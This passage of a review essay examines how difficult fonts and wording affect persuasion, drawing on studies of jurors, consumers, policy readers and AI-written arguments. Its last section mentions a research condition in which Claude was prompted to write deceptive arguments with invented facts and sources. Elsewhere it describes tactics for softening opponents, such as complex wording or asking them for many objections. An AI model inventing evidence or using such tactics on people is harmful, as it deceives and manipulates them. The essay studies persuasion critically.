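| Memorise | Easy | 5.84 | 4.23 | 1.61 |
| Memorise | Hard | 5.50 | 4.02 | 1.48 |

When participants received no instructions, hard wording shrank the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments by about four-fifths (p = .001 for the interaction). Strong arguments became less persuasive and weak ones more so, as the model predicts when people scrutinize arguments less. The average across both kinds barely changed, from 4.54 to 4.56, so an experiment that mixed strong and weak arguments would have shown no effect of wording.

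Students in this group also remembered less of the hard versions. When the arguments were strong, they correctly recalled an average of 3.4 points from the easy text and 1.9 from the hard one. Some may have failed to tell good arguments from bad because they hadn't understood them, rather than because they hadn't tried.

There is little sign that difficult wording motivated students to think more. Across all three groups, students who read hard wording were less certain of their opinions (4.00 out of 7, compared with 4.36). On Chaiken's account, this lower confidence should have made them think more, but they didn't report thinking more than the others.

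Thinking more did not seem to help readers much in recognizing weak arguments that were hard to read. Among students given no instructions, those who reported more thought liked the candidate less after reading the easy-to-read version of the weak arguments (r = −.49), but this correlation almost disappeared with the hard-to-read version (r = −.05). Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if more thought helps readers recognize a bad argument only when they can follow it.

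The instructions also seemed to change the effect of wording, though the evidence for this is borderline (p = .05). Among students told to evaluate the arguments, hard wording had no significant effect on the gap, although Carpenter had expected it to shrink the gap in this group as well. These students reported thinking slightly more than those given no instructions (4.30 against 4.04, p = .05), and Carpenter suggests that this extra effort made up for the difficulty.

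Carpenter says the result also fits Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process account, since people making a moderate effort could take in the easy arguments but not the hard ones. The experiment can't distinguish between the theories, because the message had no obvious source cue for readers to rely on.

Some of the wording in the hard versions was also wrong, not just difficult. The easy text says that the candidate's ideas will help him reach his goal. The hard text says that they will be "of assistance to superceding his aspiration", which seems to mean that they will help him replace the goal. Even a motivated reader could not weigh that sentence properly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about muddled, inflated prose, but somewhat weaker evidence about text that is dense but accurate.

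### A speech about plea bargaining

Carpenter's students had no opinion to defend. In *The effects of language complexity in a counterattitudinal appeal to laypeople*, Obertynski (1996) tested a harder case by having 167 undergraduates listen to a speech that opposed their views on plea bargaining. The speaker had high or low status, the wording was simple or complex, and the arguments were meant to be strong or weak.

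This design could have shown in one experiment whether complex wording makes people rely less on arguments and more on status. But the attempt to vary argument strength failed, so Obertynski couldn't test whether wording changed its effect. The thoughts that students wrote down afterwards provide only indirect evidence.

Students' attitudes were related to both their favourable and their unfavourable thoughts about the issue when the wording was simple, but only to their favourable thoughts when it was complex. Obertynski took this as a tentative sign that students scrutinised the simple speech more. If so, students who had objections to the complex speech didn't use them much in forming an opinion. But a correlation can be significant in one group and not in another without the two correlations being reliably different, and thoughts might follow from attitudes instead of causing them.

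The topic was also a problem, because a controversial plea bargain had taken place locally around the time of the study. Men were more favourable to the issue than women, recalled more of the arguments and were less frustrated while listening. Obertynski concluded that models of this kind may not apply well to issues that people feel strongly about. That matters here because counterattitudinal messages are often about such issues.

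Hafer, Reynolds and Obertynski published a paper on the same question in *Social Cognition* the same year. Later researchers cite it for the conclusion that people judge a simply worded message on its merits and a complex one more by cues such as the speaker's status. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this, but Obertynski's thesis cannot support a conclusion this firm.

### Experts in court

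Jurors should be a favourable case for the idea that difficulty motivates people, because they know their decision matters and can't leave when the evidence gets technical. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) assumed that jurors would be motivated, and asked what they would do when they couldn't follow an expert.

The researchers recruited 54 adults around Princeton, New Jersey, with a median age of 48, and showed them an hour-long video of a fictional trial. A man claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. His expert witness spoke in either plain or technical language. For example, the expert said in the plain version that PCBs caused liver disease in animals, but in the technical version mentioned "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis". Graduate students in molecular biology judged that both versions conveyed the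 same information.

The expert also had either prestigious credentials, including 45 published articles on cancer, or more modest ones. The opposing expert always used technical language and had prestigious credentials.

| The plaintiff's expert | Jurors who voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, prestigious | 11 of 12 | 96% |
| Technical, modest | 10 of 16 | 49% |
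| Plain, prestigious | 9 of 14 | 53% |
| Plain, modest | 10 of 12 | 70% |

Credentials mattered more when the evidence was hard to follow. Prestigious credentials nearly doubled jurors' estimates when the testimony was technical, but the expert with modest credentials did slightly better when it was plain. The latter difference was not significant.

The verdicts are weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They report that credentials significantly affected verdicts when the testimony was technical (p = .001), but running the same test on the counts in the table, which follow from their reported percentages, gives a two-sided p of about .18. The probability estimates, which use more information than a yes-or-no vote, showed a clearer interaction between wording and credentials (p < .001). But the whole study had fewer people than many single groups in later font experiments, and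 the researchers assigned jurors to the versions in small viewing groups rather than individually.

The jurors may have understood the technical testimony. They averaged 7.3 out of 10 on a true-or-false test about the trial, with no difference between the versions, and guessing would produce about 5. But the researchers thought the scores were too high overall to reveal differences. A juror could also remember that a scientist mentioned tumours in rats without knowing how much this proves about people.

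Jurors in this experiment relied more on credentials when the language was technical. Argument strength didn't vary, so the experiment doesn't show whether technical language also made them worse at telling good evidence from bad. They may have relied on credentials partly because they could understand a list of degrees and publications more easily than a list of liver diseases.

In other work by the same team, jurors' perceptions also depended on whether the expert was paid, and complex testimony increased the influence of both pay and credentials, according to NSF, the US science agency that funded the research. Cooper and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in which people relied on the source's apparent expertise when a message was complex but examined the content when it was simple.

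In the mock trial, the prestigious expert was far more convincing when using technical language than when using plain language. But jurors seemed to rely most on credentials in the technical condition, so this result is poor support for the idea that difficult wording persuades by making people scrutinize arguments more carefully. The jurors may have taken the difficulty itself as a sign of depth.

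In Hansford and Coe's Supreme Court experiment, however, complex language weakened source cues instead of strengthening them, perhaps because cues about a familiar court work differently from the credentials of an unknown chemist. *Persuasion and Pragmatics* tested whether a credible source leads people to interpret an obscure text more favourably, and found that the text's difficulty had no significant effect on attitudes.

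### Choosing a blender

Alter and colleagues' persuasion experiment found that people relied less on cues when the font was hard to read, but Mohsenin and Munz (2025), in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*, found that they relied more on cues. Their paper reports six preregistered experiments with about 4,800 people in total.

Participants chose between two products. One had better specifications, and the other had a better cue, such as a well-known brand or a recommendation. The researchers made the product information hard to read with an awkward font or a distracting background image. In every experiment, this led more people to choose the product with the better cue:

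| Experiment | People | Easy to read | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blenders | 601 | 24.2% | 35.1% |
| 2. Coffee grinders | 1,807 | 54.2% | 64.4% |
| 3. Kitchen appliances | 602 | 18.0% | 34.5% |
| 4. Blenders, background image | 600 | 34.9% | 60.6% |
| 5. Steam irons, background image | 604 | 30.3% | 42.7% |
| 6. Toasters (those choosing what to buy) | About half of 604 | 19.9% | 40.4% |

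Some people may have given up on the hard text and picked at random, but this can't explain all the results. Random picking would move any percentage towards 50, which is the direction of the change in four of the experiments. In the coffee grinder experiment, however, the share was already above half and rose further, and in the fourth experiment it rose from about a third to well over half. People in the coffee grinder experiment also had a chance of winning the product they chose, so they had some reason to choose carefully.

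The researchers checked whether people had skipped the hard text. In the first experiment, the effect remained among those who could recall all the product features (30.5% against 21.2%, p = .023). However, only 210 people could do so with the hard font, compared with 250 with the easy one, so the two groups may no longer have been alike, because people who persevere with a hard font might differ from those who never had to.

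One group in the third experiment read the hard font after a warning that it would make reading harder. Of this group, 24.5% chose the product with the better cue, compared with 34.5% of those who had no warning (p = .029). This suggests that people were partly mistaking difficult print for a difficult decision, and simplifying the decision in response. The alarm hypothesis relies on the same misattribution, but holds that it makes people think more carefully.

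Mohsenin (2024), in *Less Explored Aspects of Disfluency*, reports that the effect is strongest among people who decide quickly and with little effort, and that it vanishes when they know where the difficulty comes from. "Vanishes" may be too strong for the third experiment, where the warned group still chose the better cue 6.5 points more often than people with the easy font. That difference wasn't significant, but the result isn't convincing evidence that the effect was absent.

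In the fourth experiment, people also rated how they had made their choice. Those who saw the background image reported relying a little more on shortcuts and thinking a little less systematically. But they might have called their choice intuitive because they had picked a famous brand, so the choices are better evidence than the ratings.

The sixth experiment helps explain why these results differ from those with maths problems. Some people chose the toaster they would buy, while others judged which toaster had the better specifications. In the first group, the font doubled the share who chose the recommended toaster. In the second, the share rose only from 9.9% to 15.9%, which wasn't significant (p = .13). The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .030).

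Mohsenin and Munz argue that people are tempted to use shortcuts when any reasonably good choice will do, but that shortcuts are useless for questions with one right answer. For example, a famous brand can help someone choose a toaster but not work out the price of a ball. Similarly, Carpenter found that difficult wording had the largest effect on students who hadn't been told to evaluate or memorise the arguments. Most readers of leaflets and opinion columns don't have such instructions either.

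### Which way the evidence points

The evidence favours the view that people scrutinise arguments less when the wording is difficult. Carpenter's result is the most direct, because difficult wording reduced the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments. The mock trial also suggests that people rely more on credentials when they can't easily follow the evidence. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. Carpenter's main finding comes from 120 students reading about an imaginary politician, some of it in garbled English, and Hansford and Coe's finding about source cues doesn't fit the pattern.

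The evidence that people rely more on cues is stronger for hard-to-read print, at least when they are shopping. Mohsenin and Munz used large samples and preregistered their studies, so their results deserve more weight than Alter and colleagues' single experiment. But they didn't test whether a font changes how well people tell a strong argument from a weak one. Choosing a blender by its brand rather than its specifications resembles following a cue rather than weighing arguments, but it is also different from forming a political opinion.

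None of these experiments found that difficulty made people better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Carpenter told some students to evaluate the arguments, which gave them the most reason to persevere. Even they distinguished strong arguments from weak ones no better in hard wording than in easy wording, though their effort may have kept the hard wording from making their judgments worse.

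## When difficult text persuades more than easy text

Easy text usually persuades more than hard text, but researchers have found some readers, products and situations for which that advantage disappears or reverses. Hard text might persuade people even if they weigh its arguments no better. The difficulty might soften opponents' views or make them doubt their own objections. People might also take it as a sign that something is deep or rare.

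### Readers who already disagree

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. Hernandez (2013), in *Disfluency disrupts the confirmation bias*, argued that hard-to-read text could weaken this bias by prompting people to read more carefully. He ran two experiments with the psychologist Jesse Lee Preston.

In the first experiment, 133 undergraduates rated themselves from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, then read a short article in favour of capital punishment. Half read it in Times New Roman, and the others read it in a hard-to-read pale grey, bold, italic Haettenschweiler. They answered six questions about the article, including how intelligent they found the argument and how far they believed its facts.

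With the clear font, conservatives tended to agree with the article and liberals tended to reject it. Pacific Standard's *Typeface Value* reports no significant relationship between people's politics and their agreement when the font was hard to read.

A hard-to-read font helps a campaigner only if the audience is mostly hostile, because it also made readers inclined to agree with the article less supportive. Hernandez summarizes the result as people supporting their side less when they read *counterarguments* in hard print. But the conservatives in this experiment read an article they were inclined to agree with, so a fairer hearing for the other side can't explain why they became less supportive. Perhaps they read closely and found the article weak, or perhaps the font just annoyed them.

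The evidence is also weaker than it sounds. Each group had only about 66 people and, as with Obertynski's correlations, a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the two groups differ. The questions also measured what people thought of the article, not what they now thought of capital punishment.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave people a bias instead of relying on one they already had. An online panel of 398 people read about a man charged with robbery. Some first read a glowing description of him, while others read that he was cold, critical and difficult to deal with. Everyone then read the same facts of the case, either in clear print or in smaller print photocopied three times to degrade it. The University of Illinois News Bureau calls the evidence against the man "rather sketchy".

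People who had read the unflattering description were more likely to find him guilty when the print was clear, but not when it was degraded. The difference appeared with both kinds of print when people were under time pressure or had a lot to memorise, which makes sense if they needed spare attention to read more carefully. But Hernandez concedes that the evidence doesn't directly show that people processed the text more deeply.

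A later attempt to find the same effect failed. *The Effect of Confirmation Bias and Perceptual Disfluency on Juror Decision-Making* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, also gave people a bias towards a defendant and varied the print, but hard-to-read print didn't reduce the effect of that bias on their decisions. The bias predicted how long a sentence people suggested, while their general attitudes to the justice system predicted their verdicts. There may therefore have been little bias in the verdicts for the print to reduce, but it could have reduced the bias in the suggested sentences.

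### A policy in difficult language

Complex wording can have a similar effect to a hard font. Goldberg and Carmichael (2017) asked people to evaluate a policy proposal in simple or complex language, and compared those who had started out for it, against it or with no preference. They set out their predictions in advance, and the results confirmed them:

| Reader's earlier view | Effect of complex wording on their evaluation |
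|---|---|
| In favour | Less favourable |
| No preference | Less favourable |
| Against | Less unfavourable |

Goldberg and Carmichael think complexity made everyone give the content less weight, rather than making opponents more open-minded. They build on an experiment by Shah and Oppenheimer in which people read a negative consumer review of an MP3 player. On average, people thought the player should cost $126 if the review was in a clear font and $162 if it was in a harder one (p = .035). The harder font helped the product by making people give the criticism less weight.

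A proposal can also benefit from being hard to read. An opponent who reads it in plain English quickly sees what they dislike, but dense language makes the conflict with their own views harder to spot.

A small model with invented numbers shows when this would help:

*evaluation = w × F*

Here *F* is how well the policy fits the reader's views, and *w* is how much weight they give its content. Let F be +2 for supporters and −2 for opponents, and suppose that complex wording lowers w from 0.8 to 0.5. Supporters fall from 1.6 to 1.0, and opponents rise from −1.6 to −1.0. The average then depends on who is reading:

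| Audience | Average, simple wording | Average, complex wording |
|---|---|---|
| 70% supporters | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Evenly split | 0 | 0 |
| 70% opponents | −0.64 | −0.40 |

Complex wording raises the average for a hostile audience, but it doesn't turn any opponents into supporters, because lowering *w* can't make a negative number positive. This might be enough for a government that wants less protest about an unpopular measure, but not for a campaigner who needs opponents' votes. The model also leaves out people with no preference, who liked the simple version better.

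This is only one experiment, though the predictions came before the data. Opponents may also have been milder because they hadn't understood what the policy would do, in which case they might be as hostile as ever once somebody explained it.

### Political speeches

If opponents are less hostile to complex language, politicians might do better to avoid plain speech with people who disagree with them. In *How informative and persuasive is simple elite communication*, Amsalem (2019) tested simple and complex political rhetoric in two experiments. Simple rhetoric swayed opinion in like-minded audiences but not in polarised ones.

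The result for like-minded audiences fits Goldberg and Carmichael's finding that supporters prefer simple wording. The result for polarised audiences supports complexity less than it might appear to, because when a simple speech fails to persuade, a complex one may fail too.

Amsalem also found that simple rhetoric was less informative than complex rhetoric, regardless of the issue or the speaker's party. This weakens the experiments as evidence about difficulty, because audiences may have reacted to the extra information in the complex speeches rather than to the effort of following them.

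Complexity could even entrench disagreement. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* points out that complex numerical evidence, such as the reproduction number of a virus, lets people rely on what they already believe. Someone who can't work out what the number means may assume that it supports their side. Hansford and Coe also found no evidence in their experiment with court decisions that complex language persuades doubters.

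### Careful reading or less weight?

Hernandez thinks that difficult text makes people read more carefully, while Goldberg and Carmichael think that it makes readers give the content less weight. Both explanations predict that difficult text will make opponents less opposed and supporters less enthusiastic, so neither experiment's main result supports one explanation over the other.

The mock trial comes closest to testing whether people read difficult text more carefully or just give it less weight, because the researchers made only the facts of the case hard to read. The description of the man's character then stopped mattering. If people had given the facts less weight, it should have mattered more. This favours careful reading, but the evidence is weaker because the later dissertation did not find the same thing.

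Most of the other evidence suggests that readers give difficult text less weight. Complexity made supporters and people with no preference less favourable to the policy, which careful reading could explain only if the policy looked worse on closer inspection. In Carpenter's experiment with the Ukrainian candidate, difficult wording narrowed the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, at least among students given no special instructions.

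But Carpenter's students had no earlier opinion to defend. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the argument-strength test on opponents of some policy, and measure their opinion of it before and after. Suppose they start at −2 on a scale from −3 to +3. These invented scores show what each explanation predicts for their opinion afterwards:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
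|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard text, readers are more careful | −0.4 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| Hard text, readers give it less weight | −1.6 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

A wider gap in hard text would favour careful reading, and a narrower one would favour less weight.

The bottom row also shows why it matters what researchers ask about. A reader who gives a text little weight may rate it more kindly, because they haven't fully registered what they dislike about it, but change their opinion of the issue less than if the text had been easy to read. Hernandez and Preston asked about the article, and Goldberg and Carmichael asked about the proposal. A milder rating in such an experiment could come from a reader whom the text barely influenced.

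### When people doubt their own objections

Difficulty could also affect readers' thoughts about a message. In 2002, the psychologists Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed that persuasion depends on thought confidence, meaning how sure people are that their thoughts about a message are right. A reader with an excellent objection may give it little weight if they suspect they have missed something.

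In four studies, Petty, Briñol and Tormala found that people who were more confident in their thoughts about a message were more persuaded by it if those thoughts were mostly favourable, and less persuaded if they were mostly unfavourable. To vary confidence without changing the message, the researchers had some people recall times when they had felt sure of their thinking, and others recall times when they had felt doubtful.

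A rough way to write this is:

*attitude = the sum of (direction of each thought × confidence in it)*

Suppose someone reading the bridge leaflet has three objections, each scored −1, and one favourable thought, scored +1. If their confidence in each is 0.8, their attitude is:

*3 × (−1 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.8) = −1.6*

If something lowers their confidence in the objections to 0.3, it becomes:

*3 × (−1 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.8) = −0.1*

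They have gone from opposed to nearly neutral without hearing a new argument or forgetting any of their objections.

Struggling to think of something can lower confidence. In a 1991 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, but rated themselves as *less* assertive. Finding twelve was hard, and they seem to have reasoned that it would have been easy for an assertive person.

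Michaela Wänke, Gerd Bohner and Andreas Jurkowitsch (1997) used an advertisement to invite people to think of either one reason or ten reasons to choose a BMW over a Mercedes. People invited to think of ten reasons liked the BMW less than those invited to think of one.

The same logic suggests how to weaken opposition. If you ask opponents of a policy for ten objections, they may think of four good ones, struggle to find the rest, and conclude that the case against it is weaker than they thought. If you ask for only two, they will probably find them at once and feel confirmed. Wänke and Hansen (2015) note in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people's attitudes generally match the arguments they recall more closely when recalling them felt easy. They also propose that a change in ease may matter more than its level, so objections that suddenly become hard to find could shake someone more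 than objections that were never easy to find.

The feeling of difficulty may be only part of the explanation. Tormala and colleagues later argued that people who have to produce many arguments for one side also think of arguments for the other side without being asked. An opponent struggling to find a ninth objection might think of a good reason to support the policy, and that reason could help persuade them.

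These people had difficulty producing thoughts, not reading. The finding might also apply to hard text, because readers who can't pin down what a passage claims will have trouble saying what is wrong with it. That could partly explain why weak arguments did better in Carpenter's hard version. But hard text could equally make people doubt their favourable thoughts. It would then help weak arguments and hurt strong ones, as also happens when people scrutinise a message less. A researcher who measured only attitudes couldn't tell whether doubt or reduced scrutiny was responsible, and would need to ask people how sure they were of each thought.

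### A blurred story about assisted dying

Walter, Bilandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive approach to narrative persuasion*, tested whether hard-to-read text makes people less sure of their opinions. A story suits this test because people are usually too absorbed in one to argue with it. Participants read a first-person article by Brittany Maynard, a young woman with terminal brain cancer who had decided to end her life with a doctor's help. Half saw it in clear print, and the others saw a blurred and overexposed version.

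In the first experiment, with 204 people, the results were:

| Measure | Clear | Blurred | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt difficulty (1–7) | 2.45 | 2.93 | .025 |
| Certainty about their own view (1–7) | 5.34 | 4.86 | .02 |
| Relevant thoughts listed | 5.21 | 5.79 | .29 |
| Support for assisted dying (1–7) | 4.09 | 4.07 | .89 |

The blurred version made people less certain but no more supportive, and there was no reliable sign that they thought more about the story. This is another problem for Chaiken's idea that people who lack confidence will think harder, though these readers had no particular need to reach a firm view.

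The second experiment had 558 people and again found no overall effect on support (4.34 with clear print, 4.18 with blurred). This time, the researchers also varied what people expected. Before reading, some watched a moving optical illusion and were falsely told that it would make reading easier or harder. Someone who expected reading to be hard could blame the illusion, while someone who expected it to be easy would have found the blur more surprising. These are the average levels of certainty:

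| What people expected | Clear | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reading | 5.06 | 4.76 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.35 | 5.08 |
| Hard reading | 5.48 | 5.36 |

Walter and colleagues report that expectations significantly changed the blur's effect on certainty (p = .002), and take this as evidence that the feeling of difficulty caused the effect. The averages don't support this. The blur lowered certainty by 0.30, 0.27 and 0.12 points, depending on what readers expected, and with about 93 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences that small. A clearer pattern is that people who expected easy reading were less certain whichever version they read.

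Supporters and opponents of assisted dying ended up 2.23 points apart on the seven-point scale when they were very certain, but only 0.99 points apart when they were less certain. Walter and colleagues conclude from this that difficult text can bring people with strong views closer together by making them less sure.

But certainty was not randomly assigned. People who are unsure of their views often hold them less consistently, so the gap between the two sides would probably be smaller among unsure people whatever they had read.

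The estimated effect on opponents is also tiny. For each extra point of felt difficulty, opponents became 0.03 points more supportive through lower certainty, while supporters became 0.09 points less supportive. The blur raised felt difficulty by only 0.41 points. Multiplying these suggests that the blur made opponents about 0.01 points more supportive and supporters about 0.04 points less supportive.

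People who found the story harder to read were also less absorbed in it and argued against it more. Lower certainty might still make people more open to the next argument they hear, but the experiments ended too early to test this.

### Mistaking obscurity for depth

Some writers have devoted readers who admit that they don't fully understand the writing. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) called this the "guru effect". He argued that readers normally assume a writer has something worth saying, so when a passage is obscure they look for a meaning that would justify the effort. If they trust the writer, they assume that such a meaning exists even when they can't find it. They may then take their failure to find it as a measure of how deep the thought is.

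Admirers can make this worse. When they find that others also revere the writer, they trust the writer more and read the next obscure passage more generously. Since there is no clear claim to check, nothing interrupts the process.

Trusting a writer you can't follow is often reasonable. Most people couldn't follow a paper on quantum physics, but they are right to assume it makes sense to physicists. According to Sperber, readers of a guru extend the same trust without the same grounds.

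This explanation predicts that obscurity will help a writer whom readers respect, but not one they have never heard of. The mock trial about PCBs fits this prediction, though the jurors may have fallen back on the expert's credentials without finding his testimony profound.

Jordan Martin, Amy Summerville and Virginia Wickline tested the idea more directly in *Persuasion and Pragmatics*. Their first experiment found that a text's difficulty is separate from how neutral people feel about it. This distinction matters because a more credible source can sway even careful readers when a message leaves them fairly neutral, so a difficult text might seem to have a guru effect only because nobody felt strongly about it. In the second experiment, a more credible source made people more favourable to fairly neutral messages, but the difficulty of the text had no significant effect. The researchers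 concluded that the results don't support Sperber's model.

The laboratory test of Sperber's guru effect was demanding in one respect. The effect depends on reverence that builds up among followers over years, which an experimenter can't easily reproduce with a line about an author's qualifications. For the same reason, the guru effect is a poor explanation for why an ordinary leaflet persuades.

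A hard font certainly doesn't make nonsense seem deeper. Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, showed people computer-generated sentences that were grammatical but had no clear meaning, in either plain Calibri or an ornate script. People rated how profound, meaningful, believable and understandable each one was, and the researchers averaged the four ratings:

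| Material | People | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless sentences | 135 | 4.84 | 4.66 |
| Meaningless paragraphs of literary theory | 141 | 5.11 | 4.92 |
| Meaningless sentences, repeated | 250 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| Meaningless sentences and real inspirational quotations | 185 | 4.59 | 4.49 |

The drop was significant in the first three studies but not in the fourth (p = .13). Tracy and colleagues think the hard font made people more analytical, and point out that people spent longer on the sentences in that font. But a hard font could lower the "understandable" rating without making people more analytical. Only the fourth study could test whether people became better at spotting nonsense, and the font's effect was not significantly larger for nonsense than for real quotations (p = .67). The researchers did find a difference after accounting for reading time, but people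 chose how long to read, so those who read longer may already have been more sceptical.

Sperber's idea is about obscure meaning, and the meaning here was equally obscure in both fonts, so the two lines of research are compatible. Readers might think highly of a passage because they can't understand it, but less highly of it when the font is hard to read.

People can defer to institutions as well as gurus. Shockley and Fairdosi (2015) found evidence that complex policy language leads people to trust policy institutions more, apparently to compensate for feeling that the matter is beyond them. A citizen who can't follow a policy might accept it because they want to believe that somebody competent is in charge, and the arguments would play little part.

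### Rare cheese and useful effort

Difficulty can be attractive when people want something out of the ordinary. In *Making Products Feel Special*, Anastasiya Pocheptsova, Aparna Labroo and Ravi Dhar (2010) found that hard-to-read information made people value everyday products less but special-occasion products more. They argue that because people are used to processing common things easily, a product that is hard to process seems uncommon. This is a drawback in a cheese for weekday sandwiches but might be an attraction in one for a dinner party.

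Labroo and Sara Kim had made the related argument in 2009 that people pursuing a goal expect whatever helps them reach it to take effort. If so, an advertisement that is hard to read could make a product seem more useful to people who want what it offers, and put off everyone else.

Both findings run against the general pattern in consumer research. Mohsenin notes that difficulty usually lowers people's opinion of a product and often makes them put off a decision. The exceptions also depend on what people want from a product, which limits how well they apply to arguments. For example, few people want the reasons for closing a bridge to be exclusive. A reader looking for a rare insight might be more like the buyer of a special cheese, but someone would have to test that with an essay.

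### Changing what ease means

Some readers take the feeling of difficulty as a sign of depth or rarity, but interpreting that feeling differently might reverse its effect. In *The Malleable Meaning of Subjective Ease*, Briñol, Petty and Tormala (2006) tested this in two experiments by telling some people that ease was a good sign and others that it was a bad one.

People's attitudes usually follow their thoughts more closely when the thoughts come easily, and this held when people believed that ease was good. The pattern reversed when they believed that ease was bad, and they put more trust in thoughts they had struggled to produce.

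This agrees with the colour experiments, in which training with feedback taught people to associate faint print with truth. It may also help reconcile several of the findings above. A reader who thinks serious scholarship should be demanding might be impressed by dense prose that another reader would consider badly written. The legalistic terms in the Supreme Court experiment may have worked the same way.

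However, the experimenters gave participants this interpretation of difficulty just before they needed it. Outside the laboratory, people have usually found true and familiar things easy to process over their lives, so a writer can't count on them to see difficulty as a good sign. The reversal also applied to how much people trusted their own thoughts. A reader who believes that effort produces better ideas will therefore hold on more firmly to any objections they worked to come up with.

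Here are the conditions side by side. The evidence ratings apply only to persuasion by text, so an effect that is well supported for products or memories can still get a low rating.

| Condition | Effect of difficulty | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers have a prior bias, and the font is hard | Weakens the bias on both sides | Weak: two experiments, then a failed attempt to find the effect again |
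| Readers oppose a policy, and the wording is complex | Softens opponents but cools supporters and people with no preference | Moderate: one experiment that confirmed advance predictions |
| A politician addresses a polarised audience | Simple rhetoric is ineffective, but complex rhetoric isn't shown to win | Weak |
| People struggle to produce objections | Makes them more favourable | Good for the struggle itself, indirect for hard text |
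| Readers have strong views, and a story is blurred | Lowers certainty, with no overall change in support | Moderate for certainty, very weak for persuasion |
| Readers respect an obscure author | Should make the text seem deeper | Weak: the direct test found no effect of difficulty |
| People want a special product | Makes the product more attractive | Moderate for products, untested for arguments |
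| People believe that ease is a bad sign | Makes them trust hard-won thoughts more, favourable or not | Moderate in the laboratory, indirect for hard text |

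## How hard AI-written text is to read

Difficulty can help AI-written text persuade people only if they find the text difficult. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) compared arguments written by a large language model with arguments written by people. The model's arguments were more complex but just as persuasive, and he suggested that their complexity might lead readers to think more deeply.

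He measured complexity with formulas. When researchers have asked readers instead, readers have usually found AI text easier to read than human text, even where the formulas rated it harder.

### Measuring Claude's arguments

The arguments came from an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024. Its 3,832 participants rated how far they agreed with a claim, such as that companies should be free to sell lab-grown meat, before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus changed people's minds about as much as arguments by human writers did.

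The experimenters asked Claude for arguments of about 250 words in four styles. The first was meant to convince sceptics, the second mixed emotion, logic and credibility as an expert would, and the third relied on logical reasoning. The fourth was deceptive, so Claude could invent facts and sources.

To measure grammatical complexity, Carrasco-Farré used the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

*grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59*

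For a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, this gives:

*0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.6 − 15.59 = 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59 = 11.1*

A text with a readability score of 11 should suit an American eleventh-grader. Claude's arguments averaged 13.26 and the human ones 12.16, a gap of about one year of schooling. Sentences three words longer would be enough to produce that gap, as would one extra syllable in every eleven words.

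The formula is a rough guide to difficulty. *VESSI* (2026), a paper on AI for surveillance, notes that its coefficients came from fitting a line to US Navy technical documents and instructional materials. It also takes no account of meaning. The plain sentence about the bridge gets the same grade backwards:

> Rusting are cables its because bridge the close should city the.

Trott and Rivière (2024), in *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, tested traditional readability formulas against people's judgements of how easy 4,724 English excerpts were to read. GPT-4 Turbo predicted those judgements better than the formulas did, with a correlation of 0.76, which still leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

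Carrasco-Farré's second measure was of vocabulary. He calculated how evenly a text spreads its words, using the share *p* of the text that each different word makes up:

*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

*score = 2^H*

The score is something like a count of the different words in a text, with less credit for rare ones. A text that uses four different words equally often scores 4. "The cat saw the dog" also has four different words, but it scores 3.8 because it repeats "the". Claude's arguments scored 111.39 and the human ones 102.69.

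That makes Claude's vocabulary more varied, but not necessarily harder. "Dog", "red" and "sit" are three different words, but all of them are simple. The paper calls this measure "perplexity", but researchers who study language models normally use that word for how hard it is to predict each word from the ones before it. AI text tends to be easier to predict than human text.

The analysis also seems to count each argument three times, probably once for each person who read it. It covers 672 responses to Claude's arguments, which is 56 claims times four styles times three, and every individual word count in the paper is a multiple of three. This repetition makes the results look more precise than they are. Correcting for it would widen the 95% confidence interval for the gap in grades from about 0.8–1.4 to about 0.6–1.6, so the gap is probably real but modest.

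### Equal persuasion has many explanations

Carrasco-Farré asks why Claude's arguments did as well as easier ones, even though readers usually respond better to easy text. He suggests that readers may have put more effort into Claude's arguments, and may have taken the need for effort as a sign that the arguments had substance.

He compared the average complexity of the two sets of arguments, which he knew were equally persuasive, but didn't test whether harder arguments persuaded people more. Anthropic's data include each reader's change in agreement, so he could have checked whether it was larger for harder arguments. Even that would have shown only a correlation, since a complex argument may also contain more evidence.

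Equal totals can't distinguish between several explanations. Complexity might have had no effect. It might have made Claude 0.3 points less persuasive, with better arguments offsetting the loss, or 0.3 points more persuasive, with some weakness offsetting the gain.

Carrasco-Farré acknowledges this, saying that he did not aim to prove that any feature of the writing caused persuasion. He also offers a rival explanation, that complexity might have made Claude's arguments less persuasive but their moral language might have made up for it. Claude used 12.09 moral words per argument, compared with 9.91 for the human writers.

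Of the four styles, arguments in the expert style had about the same readability grade as the human ones (p = .945), although their vocabulary was more varied. If longer sentences and words drew readers into deeper thought, the expert style should have benefited less from this than the other three. The paper doesn't report how persuasive each style was, so readers can't check this.

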